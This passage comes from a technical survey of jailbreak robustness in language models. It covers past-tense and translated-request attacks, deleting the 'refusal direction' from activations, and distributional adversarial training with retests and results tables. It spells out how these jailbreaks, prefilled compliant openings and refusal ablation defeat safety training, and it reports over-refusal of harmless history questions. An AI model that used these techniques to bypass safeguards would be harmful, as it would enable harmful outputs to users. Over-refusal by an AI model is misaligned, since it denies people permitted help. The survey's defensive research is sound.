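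The result supports the idea of a coverage gap. After fine-tuning on a few hundred past-tense examples, the model refused past-tense versions of requests that were not among them, so it did not need an example for every topic. The mix with 2 per cent refusals gives the strongest evidence, since attack success fell by 50 points while over-refusal rose by only 3. In the other mixes the model refused much more readily in general, which would lower attack success whatever the tense. The experiment lacks a comparison model trained on 394 present-tense refusals, so it is unclear how much of the drop would have occurred with any extra refusal training.

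The training also made the model refuse more harmless requests, and the table may understate this effect. The test used 100 borderline requests, which were harmless but on the same topics as the harmful ones, apparently in their original wording. This training is most likely to cause wrongful refusals of questions about history, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion report no test of those. They point out that the 2 per cent mix compares well with Llama 3 8B, which refused 19 per cent of the borderline requests and still failed on 27 per cent of the harmful past-tense ones.

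Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, tried the same repair on small open models without adversarial training, with less success. They measured over-refusal on difficult harmless requests from the OR-Bench benchmark. For Qwen2.5 7B, a mix with 5 per cent refusals only reduced the past-tense attack's success rate from 51 to 47 per cent, while over-refusal rose from 13 to 39 per cent. With 30 per cent refusals, the attack never worked, but the model declined 98.5 per cent of the harmless requests. For Gemma 2 9B, the 5 per cent mix stopped the attack, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72 to 43 per cent. The good trade-off that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found for GPT-3.5 Turbo may therefore depend partly on that model or on OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

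Park and colleagues' method first dampens the parts of the network they link to the past-tense failure, then fine-tunes the model. It reduced attack success to between 8 and 19 per cent on the four models they tested. They describe over-refusal as minimal, yet for Qwen2.5 7B it rose from 13 to 70.5 per cent.

### Translated requests

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated all 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages with Google Translate, gave the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and translated its answers back into English. Human annotators then sorted the answers.

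| Language | Harmful answer (%) | Refusal (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Italian | 0.6 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |

The last four are low-resource languages, which have little digital text. The paper's headline figure of 79 per cent is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of these four languages. Measured the same way, the share was 22 per cent for four languages with a moderate amount of text and 11 per cent for four with plenty. In many of the unclear answers, GPT-4 wrote nonsense or only named the language or translated the request. In Hmong, GPT-4 rarely refused, but it also gave few usable answers.

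Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.6 per cent of the English prompts and to 10.2 per cent on average in the other languages. For GPT-4 the rates were 1.0 and 6.0 per cent. The results agree with those of the earlier study where the two overlap. On Bengali prompts, the same version of GPT-4 failed 12.7 per cent of the time here and 13.3 per cent in the earlier table. The earlier study's 79 per cent is much higher mostly because it used rarer languages and combined several of them. When Deng and colleagues counted a prompt as a failure if any of its nine translations drew an unsafe answer, the rate rose to 45 per cent for ChatGPT and 27 per cent for GPT-4.

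When Deng and colleagues replaced the human translations with Google's, ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 11.2 per cent, nearly the same as before, so clumsy translation does not explain these failures. An attacker can use machine translation without knowing the language. Neither paper reports that ChatGPT or GPT-4 was adversarially trained.

More data also helped with translated requests. Deng and colleagues wrote 50 English examples with ChatGPT's help, about a third of them unsafe requests with safe replies, and had ChatGPT translate them into the nine languages. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on the resulting 500 examples cut the average unsafe rate from 10.2 to 4.0 per cent. The training and test languages were the same, so the experiment does not show whether other languages would have benefited. A larger share of safety examples made the model safer but less accurate on multilingual tests of reasoning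 and common sense.

### Refusals that carry over between languages

The Italian results are a reason not to blame every failure on missing data. Safety training for these models was mostly in English, yet GPT-4 refused Italian requests as reliably as English ones. A central point of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's discussion is that refusal training carries over between languages but not between tenses. To support the claim about languages, they cite *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024).

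Li and colleagues trained models to prefer a non-toxic continuation over a toxic one for each of 24,576 English prompts. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8 to 3.9 per cent, averaged over 17 languages. For Llama 3 8B it fell from 64.2 to 20.1 per cent. This is impressive transfer, but the models were continuing text rather than responding to requests, so it doesn't show that refusals transfer across languages. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in which safeguards against malicious instructions carried over poorly, even to Chinese.

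*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested refusals with 572 harmful requests in 14 languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9 per cent of the requests in English and with 2 to 4 per cent in French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, German and Russian. The rate was 25 per cent in Japanese, 29 per cent in Korean and 83 per cent in Yoruba, a West African language. Gemma 2 9B stayed below 8 per cent in every language but Yoruba, where it complied with 57 per cent. The low rates in major languages may not all come from transfer, because the developers may have trained the models on refusals in those languages.

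Wang and colleagues also looked inside the models. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The resulting vector, the refusal direction, marks the difference that normally leads to a refusal. If $\hat r$ is this vector scaled to length 1, one can delete its component from any activation $a$:

$$a'=a-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}a .$$

A model altered in this way stops refusing. Wang and colleagues computed $\hat r$ from English requests alone, and deleting it removed most refusals in the other languages too. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked almost as well. These models therefore seem to use much the same internal mechanism to refuse in many languages, but whether a harmful request triggers it varies by language. Outside English, harmful and harmless requests lay closer together in the models' activations,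 and the harmful requests that the models failed to refuse lay between the two groups.

Most languages in that study have plenty of text. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested them on Qwen2.5 14B, an ordinary chat model. The table's resource class runs from 0 to 5, where 5 means the most data. The separation score is higher when harmful and harmless requests form more distinct clusters. The last column shows compliance after Ivanova added the English refusal direction to the model's activations.

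| Language | Resource class | Complies with harmful requests (%) | Separation score | With English direction added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9 | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7 | 0.169 | 1 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5 | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9 | 0.046 | 41 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0 | 0.065 | 43 |

Compliance rises steadily as the resource class falls. The number of speakers is a poor guide, since Yoruba has about 47 million native speakers and Belarusian about 5 million. The English direction almost restored refusals in Belarusian but only halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik requests had no reliable effect, even in their own language, probably because the model refuses so rarely in those languages that there is little to extract. Ivanova concludes that languages share refusals to varying degrees.

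The judge in both studies counts every answer that is not a refusal as compliance, so the highest compliance rates may include many muddled answers. The share of muddled answers can be large, as it was for GPT-4's replies in Hmong.

### What predicts transfer

If models represent languages similarly and tenses differently, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest, a refusal learned in English should carry over to a translated request but not to one rephrased in the past tense. The claim about languages has decent support. Li and colleagues measured how well mGPT's internal representations could match a sentence with its English translation. English training reduced toxicity more in languages with better matches, with a correlation of 0.73. Ivanova's separation scores also follow compliance closely, apart from a small reversal between Bashkir and Tajik.

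But such measures can be misleading. In Wang and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, the separation score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), although the model complied with 83 per cent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5 per cent in German. Wang and colleagues note that the harmful requests in Yoruba form a compact cluster, which raises the score even when it is close to the harmless cluster.

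The explanation is largely untested for tenses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not measure how far apart the representations of past-tense and present-tense requests are. The future tense should also have its own representation, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused nearly all future-tense requests.

Park and colleagues compared requests that a model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense with requests that it refused in both. A few attention heads, the components that pass information between token positions, mattered only in the first group. Switching these heads off lowered the success of past-tense attacks by 4 to 13 points, compared with 1 or 2 points for randomly chosen heads. Part of the failure therefore depends on heads specific to it. But most past-tense attacks still worked without those heads, and finding them does not explain why refusal training missed these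 attacks.

A different explanation is that the model detects the harm but treats the request as acceptable anyway. OpenAI's o1 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can see a summary. In successful past-tense attacks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that the summary often described the request as potentially harmful and then treated it as a historical question. This fits the weaker results for the future tense, since a question about how people once did something is more likely to be innocent than one about how they will do it. It would also help explain the drawbacks of the repair, because the model has to learn to disregard a clue that is often correct. A translation into Yoruba contains no such clue, and the model seems to fail earlier, by not detecting that the request is harmful.

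*PAST2HARM* (2026), a paper on multimodal models, states the data explanation as a proposition. It assumes that safety examples are mostly present-tense commands and infers that a model will be at least as likely to refuse any harmful request in the present tense as in the past. The multilingual results show that this does not follow from the assumption alone. Safety examples are also mostly in English, yet many models refuse Italian or German requests about as often as English ones.

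How often a model gives harmful answers in a language also depends on whether it understands the requests well enough to answer them. GPT-4 gave more harmful answers in Zulu than in Guarani mainly because far fewer of its Zulu answers were unclear. As models learn a rare language better, the rate of harmful answers in it could therefore rise before it falls, unless refusals improve at the same pace.

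Xu and colleagues classify translation as an attack that exploits the weaknesses of particular models. The results above fit that description badly, since translating requests into Yoruba worked against Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The weakness probably comes from a shortage of Yoruba text that all developers face.

### Retests on newer models

None of the models in the later tests has documented adversarial training, so the tests show only whether ordinary safety training has closed the gaps. OpenAI (2025) tested the safety of its own and Anthropic's models with some of the external safeguards relaxed. In one test, it used about 20 kinds of attack on 60 forbidden questions, including past-tense rewording and translation. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the attacks and were most vulnerable to past-tense rewording. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted that attack better,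 while the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed on it much more consistently. OpenAI gives no separate rate for each attack. Its staff also found that the automatic judge made many errors, and at least one of the published failures is a list of historical facts like those in textbooks.

Translation had little effect on the two Claude models, though in some cases they withstood requests in languages such as Guarani because they did not understand them. The o3 model failed on a small number of requests translated into low-resource languages.

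External filters can also miss rephrased requests. The o1 models came with a filter that screens requests before the model sees them. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, it blocked 78 per cent of direct requests but only 27 per cent of past-tense ones. With blocked attempts included, at least one of 20 past-tense rewordings succeeded for 84 per cent of requests to o1-mini and 78 per cent of requests to o1-preview.

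Small open models still fail often. Park and colleagues found that past-tense requests succeeded 28 to 51 per cent of the time on four of them. Circuit breakers lowered the rate by only 2 to 8 percentage points on the three models other than Llama. Their figure of 38 per cent for Gemma 2 9B, however, is about half of what Andriushchenko and Flammarion found for the same model using an earlier judge.

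Other changes of framing can also draw harmful answers. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven open models from 2023 and 2024. Prompts that presented a harmful request as hypothetical, fictional or educational drew at least partly harmful answers 53 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for direct requests. The rate ranged from 18 per cent for Llama 3 8B to 94 per cent for Mistral 7B. These numbers are provisional because the judge, Phi-4, was one of the seven models tested, and nobody had properly checked its verdicts against human labels. It rated only 2.6 per cent of all answers as fully harmful. Bisconti and colleagues' poems are stronger evidence that changes of style can still defeat refusals.

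By 2026, past-tense rewording and translation had become routine tests. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about crime in the United States, includes both and counts the most successful of three translations (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). Developers can now train on these forms, so a good score may be weak evidence of how a model handles new rewordings.

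## Training on prompts sampled from a model of the distribution

Training on a few hundred examples of refusing past-tense requests largely stopped GPT-3.5 Turbo from answering them, but only after someone had noticed that the past tense was a problem. Nobody can identify every problematic phrasing people might use. Hu and colleagues propose distributional adversarial training (DAT), which uses a generative model to sample prompts that could plausibly have led to a harmful response, then runs continuous adversarial training (CAT) on them. DAT keeps CAT's inner loop but replaces the requests it searches around, whereas *MixAT* widens the search around each request. Training on generated images had already helped image classifiers in a similar way.

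### From a harmful response to a training prompt

An ordinary language model is awkward to use for this because it works from left to right. It gives the probability $p(y\mid x)$ of a response after a prompt, whereas DAT needs prompts that fit a given response. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(x)\,p(y\mid x)}{p(y)},$$

so one would have to search all possible prompts for those that are both plausible in themselves and likely to lead to $y$. A diffusion language model avoids the search. It learns to restore tokens hidden anywhere in a text, using what stands on both sides of the gap. It therefore models prompt and response jointly and can fill in either one when given the other.

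Hu and colleagues use LLaDA, an open model of this type. It has 8 billion parameters and works by repeatedly denoising masked tokens, according to NVIDIA's software documentation page *LLaDA*. For each of 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, Hu and colleagues fix a harmful target response, put masked tokens in place of the prompt, and let LLaDA fill them in. They do this 1,000 times per behaviour, which gives 100,000 prompts.

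Many of these prompts would not get a chatbot to do anything harmful. The model that is to be trained therefore scores each one by the probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ that it would give the target response, and only the 16 best prompts for each behaviour go into the training set. CAT then runs on the resulting 1,600 prompts. The inner loop takes 20 steps for Llama 3 8B and 40 for Qwen2.5 14B. In outline, training minimises

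$$\frac{1}{1600}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x_{jk},y_j;\theta)\;+\;\lambda\,K(\theta),$$

where $x_{jk}$ is the $k$-th prompt kept for response $y_j$. The term $K(\theta)$ preserves usefulness. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions on ordinary prompts have drifted from where they started. Raising $\lambda$ makes the model more helpful and usually less robust.

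### A bound on the distance to the population risk

Hu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Write $q(y)$ for the natural distribution of harmful responses and $q(x\mid y)$ for the distribution of prompts that come before a given response. The population robust risk is then

$$R_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q(x\mid y)}\big[\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big].$$

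The surrogate risk $R_{\mathrm{diff}}$ is the same expression with the diffusion model's distribution $p_{\mathrm{diff}}(x\mid y)$ in place of $q(x\mid y)$. Suppose that the robust loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and that the total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts, averaged over $y\sim q(y)$, is at most $\varepsilon$. Then

$$|R_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\mathrm{diff}}(\theta)|\le 2M\varepsilon .$$

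The proof takes only a few lines. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any function $f$ between $-M$ and $M$,

$$|\mathbb{E}_Pf-\mathbb{E}_Qf|\le\sum_x|f(x)|\,|P(x)-Q(x)|\le M\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|=2M\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

since total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences. Take one response $y$, and let $f$ be its robust loss, $P$ the natural distribution of prompts and $Q$ the diffusion model's. The difference between the two inner averages is then at most $2M$ times the distance between the prompt distributions. Both risks average over the same responses, so averaging this inequality over $y$ gives the theorem.

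The result is correct, but it is of little use for judging a model trained with DAT. Nobody has measured $\varepsilon$, and there is no practical way to, because the natural distribution is unknown. One can only bound it from below, by finding a kind of prompt that the sampler produces more often than people do. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, generated prompts with LLaDA following the same design and found that 1.1 to 1.4 per cent were empty or contained only spaces. People presumably send almost no such prompts, so for those responses $\varepsilon$ is at least about 0.01. Prompts that look like fragments of web pages could make it much larger. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bound on the difference between population risk and surrogate risk tightens to $\varepsilon$, so a surrogate risk of 2 per cent with $\varepsilon=0.3$ would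 allow a population risk of up to 32 per cent.

Even a tiny $\varepsilon$ would not ensure that the sampler covers every phrasing. A sampler with $\varepsilon=0.01$ could omit a phrasing that makes up 1 per cent of natural prompts. The bound concerns an average, so, like the population risk, it can be small even when the model fails on rare prompts.

The theorem also compares two exact averages, whereas training uses 16 prompts per behaviour and an inner loop that may miss the worst perturbation. Finite-sample error and search error therefore add to $2M\varepsilon$. The training loss does not satisfy the boundedness condition either. Hu and colleagues point out that clipping the loss would satisfy it, but they removed the cut-off on the away loss.

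A further gap comes from the responses. The theorem draws them from $q(y)$, but the training responses belong to a list of 100 behaviours. If $r(y)$ is the distribution of responses on that list and $\varepsilon_r$ is the sampler's average error over it, the same inequality, applied twice, gives

$$|R_{\mathrm{pop}}-R_{\mathrm{list}}|\le 2M\big(\varepsilon_r+\mathrm{TV}(q(y),r(y))\big),$$

where $R_{\mathrm{list}}$ is the risk over the listed responses with sampled prompts. The extra distance is close to 1, because almost every harmful response that people could receive differs from the 100 strings on the list. The bound is then about $2M$, which is trivially true of any two averages of numbers between $-M$ and $M$. A model that refuses one harmful text will often refuse a similar one, of course, but this is a matter of how networks generalise, and total variation takes no account of similarity.

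Filtering moves the training prompts far from the natural distribution. Keeping 16 prompts out of 1,000 restricts the sampler to a region that holds about 1.6 per cent of its probability. The total variation distance between a distribution and its restriction to a region of probability $\alpha$ is $1-\alpha$, or 0.984 here. If the sampler is within $\varepsilon$ of the natural distribution, then by the triangle inequality the filtered distribution is at least $0.984-\varepsilon$ from the natural one. This bound rises as the sampler imitates natural prompts better, so the theorem applies less to the prompts that DAT trains on.

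Filtering still makes practical sense, because most natural prompts would not make the model misbehave and training on them teaches it little, while an attacker looks for the ones that would. Filtering moves DAT away from the population average and some way towards the worst case. That target may well be better, but it differs from the risk in the theorem.

### Results against five attacks

Hu and colleagues tested DAT on 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench with five attacks: GCG suffixes, rewordings by PAIR, 1,000 randomly scrambled versions of the request, 1,000 answers to the plain request, and 1,024 prompts sampled from a diffusion model. An attack succeeds on a behaviour if any answer gets a StrongREJECT harmfulness score above 0.5. The last column of the table shows how many harmless XSTest requests the model answers. All figures are percentages.

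| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Scrambled text | Plain request | Sampled prompts | At least one of five | Answers XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
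| Sampled prompts without CAT | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

On Llama, at least one attack broke 36 per cent of behaviours after DAT, compared with 77 per cent after MixAT and 88 per cent after CAT. On Qwen, the figure for DAT was 18 per cent. With 100 behaviours, the standard error of each rate is at most 5 points, so differences of this size are not sampling noise. The test was also harder than the single attempts that many papers report, because the models faced 1,024 different prompts for each behaviour.

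Nearly all of this lead, however, comes from the sampled prompts. The share of behaviours broken by at least one of the other four attacks must lie between the highest of their four rates and the sum of the four. On Llama, that share is between 8 and 18 per cent for DAT, between 13 and 17 for CAT, and between 4 and 10 for MixAT, so MixAT would probably rank first without the sampled prompts. On Qwen, DAT and MixAT would be about level, at 5 to 8 and 5 to 7 per cent.

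The sampled test prompts come from the same kind of generator as DAT's training prompts. They cover different behaviours, so the model has not seen them, but it has learned to refuse prompts with this generator's patterns, including any odd ones. R2D2's strong result against GCG, the attack used in its training, did not extend to PAIR. DAT's result is less narrow, because sampled prompts vary far more than optimised suffixes, but the size of its lead still depends on using an attack that favours it. A fairer test would use prompts from an unrelated generator or from people.

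### Sampling and perturbation protect against different attacks

Hu and colleagues also trained Llama on the sampled prompts without perturbing the embeddings. Comparing this model with the original model, CAT and DAT shows what the sampled prompts and the perturbations each contribute.

| Training | Success of sampled prompts (%) | Success of scrambled text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98 | 99 |
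| Embedding attacks only (CAT) | 88 | 0 |
| Sampled prompts only | 23 | 88 |
| Both (DAT) | 32 | 0 |

CAT and training on sampled prompts alone each fail on 88 per cent of behaviours overall, but against different kinds of attack. Embedding attacks taught the model to withstand damaged versions of a request but hardly helped with new wordings, while sampled prompts did the reverse. Hu and colleagues conclude that a defence needs both a good approximation of the data distribution and a good search around each prompt, and the table supports this well. The table is also the clearest evidence in the paper for a coverage gap, since changing the training prompts, without attacking the embeddings, removed most of the failures on sampled prompts.

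DAT, which combines the two kinds of training, did slightly worse than training on sampled prompts without embedding attacks. It failed on 32 per cent of behaviours against sampled prompts, which was 9 percentage points higher, and the share of harmless requests it answered was 7 points lower. The 9-point difference could be chance, but it is plausible that the two kinds of training compete for the model's capacity.

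### More samples and better samples

If attacks succeed because training missed some prompts, training on more prompts should help. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of distinct sampled prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of sampled-prompt attacks on Llama fell from 54 to 22 per cent. The model answered around 40 per cent of XSTest requests throughout. In the main results, the model trained by DAT with 16 prompts per behaviour answered 46.4 per cent of XSTest requests and failed on 32 per cent of behaviours, so the two runs probably used different settings.

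Hu and colleagues present this trend as evidence for their theorem. The trend fits the general idea behind DAT, but $\varepsilon$ describes the sampler and does not change with the number of prompts drawn from it. Drawing more prompts reduces the finite-sample error, which the theorem leaves out.

Training with one sampled prompt per behaviour gave an attack success rate of 54 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for CAT, which starts from requests that people wrote. This suggests that replacing a blunt written request with a sampled prompt helps about as much as going from one sampled prompt per behaviour to sixteen. The comparison is rough, because the runs differ in other ways and the CAT model answered more harmless requests.

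Hu and colleagues also trained a model on the 16 worst prompts of each 1,000 instead of the 16 best. At equal helpfulness, the model trained on the best prompts withstood sampled prompts on 78 per cent of behaviours, while the model trained on the worst withstood them on 39 per cent. Training on a single good prompt per behaviour gave 46 per cent, so the number of prompts alone cannot explain DAT's results.

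The experiment does not establish Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the training prompts must be data-specific, meaning likely to draw a harmful response under the data distribution itself. They ranked the prompts by how likely the model was to give the harmful response, so the best ones are those that work. A prompt that does not work leaves training with little to correct, whether or not people would write it. Separating the two properties would require prompts that work equally well but that nobody would write, such as 16 GCG suffixes per behaviour. MixAT's weakness against sampled prompts is also inconclusive. Hu and colleagues attribute it to MixAT's reliance on model-specific attacks such as GCG, but GCG suffixes are only a tenth of its training mix, and the paraphrases in the rest are fluent English. Even the worst sampled prompts seem to have helped, since the model trained on them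 failed on 61 per cent of behaviours, compared with 88 per cent for CAT.

### Reweighting an existing list

Sampling is not the only way to make a training set harder. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the existing prompts and change how much each one counts. Their method, WARDEN, applies distributionally robust optimisation with a set of distributions around the training data defined by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In place of the average loss, it minimises

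$$\lambda\rho+(\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\exp\!\Big(\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\Big),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th perturbed prompt, $\rho$ limits how far the weights may move from equality, $\kappa$ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable, and the method adjusts $\lambda$ during training. The effect is to weight each prompt in proportion to $\exp(L_i/(\lambda+\kappa))$. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a loss of 1, the others have a loss of 0, and $\lambda+\kappa=0.2$. The failing prompt then receives 60 per cent of the weight instead of 1 per cent.

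Adding WARDEN to CAT helped on familiar tests. On Mistral 7B, it lowered the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 10 per cent to just under 6. It helped most with a weaker variant of CAT, where the rate fell from 44 to 21 per cent. On Llama 3 8B, one version cut the rate to zero but answered only 65 per cent of a set of simple harmless queries.

Each of these rates is based on 40 requests. The four attacks were plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, GCG, and AutoDAN, which searches for readable jailbreak prompts. None of them used sampled prompts, so the results cannot be compared directly with those of DAT. The two methods also address different errors, since reweighting cannot supply a phrasing that the list lacks. They could be combined by reweighting the 1,600 sampled prompts, but neither paper reports trying this.

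### An independent retest

Akhondzadeh and colleagues retested the DAT models that Hu and colleagues had released, using their own implementation of the same five attacks. Most of the results were close to the original ones, but their version of PAIR succeeded far more often against every model. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the original paper's success rate, then the retest's.

| Model (%) | PAIR | Sampled prompts | At least one of five |
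|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 30 → 70 | 98 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama, latent adversarial training | 15 → 56 | 94 → 92 | 94 → 96 |
| Llama, circuit breakers | 9 → 48 | 92 → 92 | 94 → 98 |
| Llama, DAT | 8 → 38 | 32 → 15 | 36 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 45 → 92 | 99 → 98 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen, DAT | 0 → 35 | 14 → 11 | 18 → 44 |

DAT kept its advantage on sampled prompts when retested on a new set, though these again came from LLaDA. It did even better than before on Llama, perhaps because the released weights are not the ones used in the paper. The retest reproduced the MMLU scores of all the other models exactly, but not that of the Llama DAT model. DAT still looks much better than latent adversarial training or circuit breakers. Akhondzadeh and colleagues did not retest CAT or MixAT, and MixAT had one of the lowest PAIR rates in the original results, so it is unclear how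 much of DAT's lead over its closest rival would remain.

PAIR tests coverage better than the sampled prompts do, because its rewordings are readable English from a source not used in DAT's training. A stronger version of PAIR succeeded on more than a third of behaviours with only 20 attempts each. DAT more than halved PAIR's success on Qwen and nearly halved it on Llama, so the training also protects against other rewordings, but far less than the original PAIR figures of 0 and 8 per cent suggested.

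Akhondzadeh and colleagues also attacked the Qwen DAT model on the 100 HarmBench behaviours it had been trained on. About 228,000 attempts produced only 144 harmful answers, but these were spread over 49 behaviours. PAIR produced 130 of the answers, and sampled prompts produced the other 14. On the unseen JailbreakBench behaviours, nearly the same set of attacks succeeded on 44. The two lists may differ in difficulty, but there is no sign that the model was safer on the behaviours it had trained on. Training on more behaviours would therefore probably not have stopped PAIR. The model still failed on some wordings of requests whose harmful answers it had already learned to avoid.

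### A single stock refusal

DAT makes models refuse many harmless requests. In the original tests, the share of XSTest requests answered fell from 66.0 to 46.4 per cent for Llama and from 74.8 to 46.4 per cent for Qwen. With CAT, Llama also answered 46.4 per cent, but Qwen answered 54.4 per cent. General knowledge suffered little. MMLU scores were unchanged for Llama and 1.6 points lower for Qwen, though Qwen also lost nearly 5 points on a set of easy science questions.

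Hu and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and the number of attack steps, and found that models trained with DAT were more robust than those trained with CAT or MixAT at every level of helpfulness they compared. DAT models that were nearly as helpful as the original model were still about as robust as models trained with the earlier methods. The researchers measured robustness here only with sampled prompts, which favours DAT, as it does in the main results.

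The DAT models almost always give the same refusal. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of 100 plain harmful requests. The original Qwen model gave 99,699 different answers out of 100,000, while the DAT version gave 268, one of which made up 99.66 per cent of the total. For the DAT version of Llama, the most common answer made up 99.74 per cent. Adversarial training does not always have this effect, since the released Llama model with latent adversarial training gave 93,916 different answers.

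They then measured how training had changed the probability of fixed texts. On Qwen, the average log-probability per token of DAT's stock phrase, "Sorry, I can't do that.", rose by 4.0. It fell by 45.5 for refusals worded differently and by 105.8 for harmful answers. A fall of 45.5 means that each token became, on average, more than $10^{19}$ times less likely. The model thus learned to produce one particular sentence and nearly lost the ability to refuse in any other way. The missing cut-off on the away loss may have contributed.

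Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which evaluates the model's answer only along two fixed texts, the refusal and the harmful target. Let $r(x,w)$ be the probability that the model ends up refusing the request $x$ after beginning its answer with the words $w$. Training can bring $r(x,\varnothing)$, the probability of refusing from a fresh start, close to 1 without affecting $r(x,w)$ for a compliant opening $w$ that appears in neither text. They prove that two models can have the same training loss even though one always returns to a refusal after $w$ and the other never does. If $w$ is rare, the two models are almost equally likely to refuse from a fresh start.

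The proof assumes that a model's behaviour after one opening can vary independently of its behaviour after another. In a real network the same weights govern both, so the proof shows what the loss allows but cannot predict a trained model's behaviour. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested what trained models do by giving each one the first few tokens of a compliant answer and letting it continue. After eight tokens, the Qwen DAT model had almost stopped refusing, but it seldom went on to comply. Most of its answers broke off or repeated the same token endlessly. The Llama DAT model complied 9 per cent of the time and explicitly refused 16 per cent of the time.

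Broken output counts as safe in an attack success rate, and it is certainly better than a harmful answer. But it suggests that the model has not learned what to do once an answer has started badly. This is a gap in training's coverage of how responses begin, and adding more prompts might not close it, however many are added.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues' own method lets the model answer an attacked prompt, then trains it at every token of that answer towards what it would have said next given the plain request. Two rounds of this on top of DAT lowered the share of behaviours broken on Qwen from 44 per cent to 1. The training attacks included all the main types in the test, including PAIR, so the 1 per cent mainly measures robustness to types of attack the model had trained on. The model also became less helpful, answering 35.2 per cent of XSTest requests in their measurements, down from 50.0.

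### Past-tense and translated requests

Hu and colleagues introduce the problem with two examples, past-tense rewording and translation, but neither is among the five attacks they report. The retest did not include them either, so the claim that DAT fixes these failures has no direct support so far.

This training may help with past-tense requests, because LLaDA learned from ordinary text, where questions about how people once did something are common. Some of the 100,000 sampled prompts probably take that form, though how many survived the filter is unknown. The training seems less likely to help with translated requests. The sampler generates prompts to fit a given response, and text seldom switches language between a question and its answer, so an English response should lead almost entirely to English prompts, however many are sampled. Covering requests in Bengali or Zulu would probably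 require starting from harmful responses in those languages, and LLaDA would need to have learned enough of each language to write plausible questions.

A test on past-tense requests would also need harmless questions about the past as a control. XSTest includes 25 about historical events. In Akhondzadeh and colleagues' measurements, the original Qwen model refused none of them, while the DAT version refused 14. A model that refuses harmless history questions this often would resist many past-tense attacks without being any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

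## Training against people, learned attackers and mixtures of attacks

Developers can also find new training prompts by paying people to break the model, by training a second language model to do so, or by combining several known attacks. These methods usually increase both the number and the variety of prompts, so it is hard to tell which change made a model safer. The most informative experiments hold the number of prompts fixed or test the model on families of attack that were left out of its training.

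### People attacking a classifier of violent text

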